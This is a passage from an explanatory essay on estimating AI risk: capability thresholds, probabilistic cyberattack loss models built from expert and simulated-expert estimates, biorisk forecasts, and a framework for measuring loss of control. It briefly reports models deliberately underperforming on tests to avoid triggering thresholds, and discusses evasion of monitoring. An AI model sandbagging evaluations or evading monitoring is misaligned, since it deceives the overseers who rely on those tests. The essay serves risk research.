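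These rules let a company act on what a model can do today, without a forecast for 2050. But choosing the threshold and deciding which protections are enough still involves judging how likely and how bad the harm would be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises companies to write down their assumptions, such as what skills and resources an attacker would need. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, objects that people can interpret words like "meaningful" in different ways and that companies can easily revise a threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

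Thresholds might also fail against an AI like the one in the takeover scenario, because it could avoid triggering them by deliberately doing badly on the tests, as some models have done in experiments.

### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI wants companies to estimate the harm itself, as the nuclear industry learned to do. Before 1975, regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. That year, the study WASH-1400 calculated the probabilities of many kinds of accident. Critics attacked it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that small failures contributed more to the danger than the major disasters regulators had focused on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with small failures. US regulators later limited the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

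*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to people who use AI for cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving from one machine to another.

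The researchers began with a world without useful AI. In one model, a ten-person ransomware gang attacks small companies, and they had to estimate how many attacks it attempts each year. They got 150 from the gang's working time, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from supposing that a gang would need about one ransom a month to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500.

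The researchers then estimated how much AI would change these numbers, using models' scores on two sets of hacking tasks, one made of puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated, for example, how likely the gang would be to get through a given step with help from an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert had to make about 50 such estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them.

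That took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of yearly losses. Each combination used only one expert's answers, which avoided mixing optimists' and pessimists' views, a problem that weakened Bates's simulations.

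| Part of the calculation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Which attacks to model | Judgement, guided by past attacks |
| Attacks without AI | Incomplete records, with judgement filling the gaps |
| What AI can do | Measured scores on hacking tasks |
| How those abilities would change an attack | Judgement: nine people for one model, a simulated panel for eight |
| Combining the estimates | Arithmetic, on the assumption that the factors are independent |

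The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models and lowered them in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed some of the very large losses from the average. On the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare simulated and human experts, the two groups usually gave similar probabilities, but the increase in total risk estimated by the humans could be more than ten times as large. The human experts also made odd mistakes. One estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI.

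The researchers don't recommend using the exact figures for decisions. They haven't checked the figures against real attacks, and they assumed that defenders would not improve. By the grades used earlier, the results are informed guesses, because the step from test scores to successful attacks depends on judgement. Even so, a critic can dispute individual inputs, such as the 200 attacks a year or one expert's view of a single step, which is impossible when a figure of 10% is given without its inputs.

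One critic asked SaferAI whether experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, since they could then allow for things the model omits, such as criminals rushing into a newly profitable kind of attack. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that the model shows where the risk comes from, but admitted that errors in combining the answers might cancel the benefit. It also said it was pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach for loss of control.

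### Where a model has something to work with

Halstead and Righetti's 2026 study, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how a very uncertain model can still help with a decision. They examined worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. The hardest part of building such a worm is finding a flaw that lets it take over widely used software without a user clicking anything. In their model, if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to find such a flaw within three months, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

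A safeguard that removed a tenth of that increase would save between $100 million and $1 billion a year once AI had the ability. Anywhere in that range, it would be worthwhile at $50 million a year but not at $2 billion. The estimate is still rough, since only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey and they disagreed about how willing states would be to release such a worm, but it starts from worms that actually spread and did damage.

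Conditional estimates like this can also remain useful when forecasts of AI progress turn out to be wrong. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach this level in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that date too late, because Anthropic's Mythos model is so much better at exploiting flaws, but the estimate of what would follow doesn't depend on the date. Something similar happened in biology. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, given various AI abilities and safeguards. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. A model had done so by April 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models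 and the efficacy of safeguards*. Officials could then use the estimates already made for a world in which AI had that ability.

Researchers have begun to measure loss of control in a similar way. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides it into a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 testable aspects. The measured risk varied across 13 leading models in ways that ability alone didn't explain. Further training and monitoring aimed at a model's weaknesses lowered its measured risk.

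A company could use such results to decide which model to hold back or which weakness to fix first. Turning them into a probability of takeover is much harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as still much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Halstead and Righetti could compare their model's output with the damage from two real worms, but there is no past AI takeover to check a test score against.
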